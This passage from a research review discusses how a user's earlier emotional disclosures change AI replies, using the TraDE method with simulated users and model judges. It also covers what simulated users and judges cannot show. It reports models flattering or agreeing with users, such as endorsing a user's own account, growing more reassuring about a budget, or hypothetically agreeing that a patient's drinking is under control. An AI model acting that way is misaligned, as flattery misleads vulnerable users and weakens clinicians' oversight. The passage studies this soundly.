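3. A language model writes the user's messages. Another model checks their depth and sends back any that miss the target, for up to 12 attempts.
4. After different histories, the tested model receives the same message from the same fictional user.
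5. Three models judge the replies using AnthroBench, INTIMA and ELEPHANT, a benchmark for flattering or overly agreeable advice.

Across four models, earlier disclosure changed the replies in 119 of 832 comparisons (14%). The correction for multiple testing aims to limit false positives to about 5% of positive results, so only about six of the 119 should be false. The biggest differences were in whether the replies accepted the user's own account. For example, when one user described focusing on work and climbing after a gradual build-up, the model called this "a really smart and protective way to manage your energy", but when the conversation had been deep from the start, it called the same habits a "shield" against what the user was really feeling.

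The effects also lasted. Of 38 differences present at the end of a deep exchange, 30 remained after four shallow turns, at a median of 58% of their original size. One user mentioned panic attacks and then moved on to scheduling. When the user later needed to find a project's marking criteria, the model advised them on what to do "if searching starts another panic attack". Some people would find this attentive and others intrusive, but Kwok and colleagues didn't ask anyone how it came across.

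It is less clear which features of the earlier conversation matter. Changing only the deepest point or the order of disclosures made little difference, while changing depth and duration together affected 20% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues suggest that accumulated exposure matters most, but they acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of depth, duration and recency.

They also compared eight models with human supporters in a collection of 1,300 emotional support conversations. Since people don't follow scripts, they used an algorithm that stretches or compresses a conversation's sequence of depths to find the closest match. For several behaviours, models differed from people most consistently when the user drew back. For example, two of the eight models differed from people in how their tendency to agree changed as users opened up, but seven differed as users drew back. In one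 conversation, when a worried student changed the subject, the human supporter went along and asked for their test score. GPT-4.1 became more reassuring about a user's budget after a deep disclosure.

That contrast may partly reflect sample size. Only 39 human conversations matched the pattern of opening up, compared with 202 for drawing back, and differences are easier to detect with more data. Kwok and colleagues cut the larger group to 39 and found similar human curves, but this doesn't show that the models would still have differed significantly from humans. The contrast was also slightly reversed for empathy, where five models differed from humans as users opened up and four as they drew back.

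TraDE measures how a user's disclosures affect the model, and a developer could adapt it to study the model's claims about itself. For example, the intake interviewer might make no claims about itself in its first reply but start claiming similar troubles once a patient has described theirs. The developer could detect this by asking the interviewer the same question after the patient has disclosed a little and after the patient has disclosed a lot. This test would also show whether the interviewer can return to arranging an appointment when the patient wants to.

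### What simulated users and model judges cannot show

A simulated user can draw out a model's claims about itself, but it does not reliably show whether those claims would make a person confide. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) reports that the two most common problems with simulated patients are oversharing and too little variety. *PatientAct* (2026) reports that simulated therapy clients disclose too readily, which inflates the scores of AI therapists. If a simulated patient confides no matter what the AI says, all five versions of a line will seem to work.

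*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer service tasks. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76 out of 100, while groups of people compared with each other scored about 93. The simulators were too cooperative and gave all their information at once. They also rarely objected to errors, which would make a test of reliance useless. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users were least accurate at representing speakers of African American and Indian English, so a test could also misjudge how a line works for these groups.

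Simulated users can seem realistic and still behave unlike people. Human raters gave AnthroBench's simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.47 for the models it talked to. But it had no private life to protect and couldn't later regret what it had said.

Model judges are more reliable for comparing averages than for assessing single replies. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between model judges' and people's scores for individual replies ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each model. A developer could reasonably use model judges to compare two versions of an assistant, but shouldn't rely on them alone to determine whether a particular reply to a distressed patient was acceptable.

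Model judges may also apply the wrong criteria. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical conversations, a model judge rated polite and accurate replies as flawless, while human raters looked for emotional validation and disagreed. TraDE's three judges were also among the four models in its tests of earlier disclosure, which is a further weakness because a model may fail to detect habits it shares with the model it is judging.

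Asking users which reply they prefer isn't a sufficient test. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) points out that ratings of helpfulness or preference don't directly measure what a reply does, such as whether it endorses something the user has said. A patient might like an AI intake interviewer that agrees their drinking is under control. A clinician should therefore review a sample of its conversations, including some with satisfied patients.
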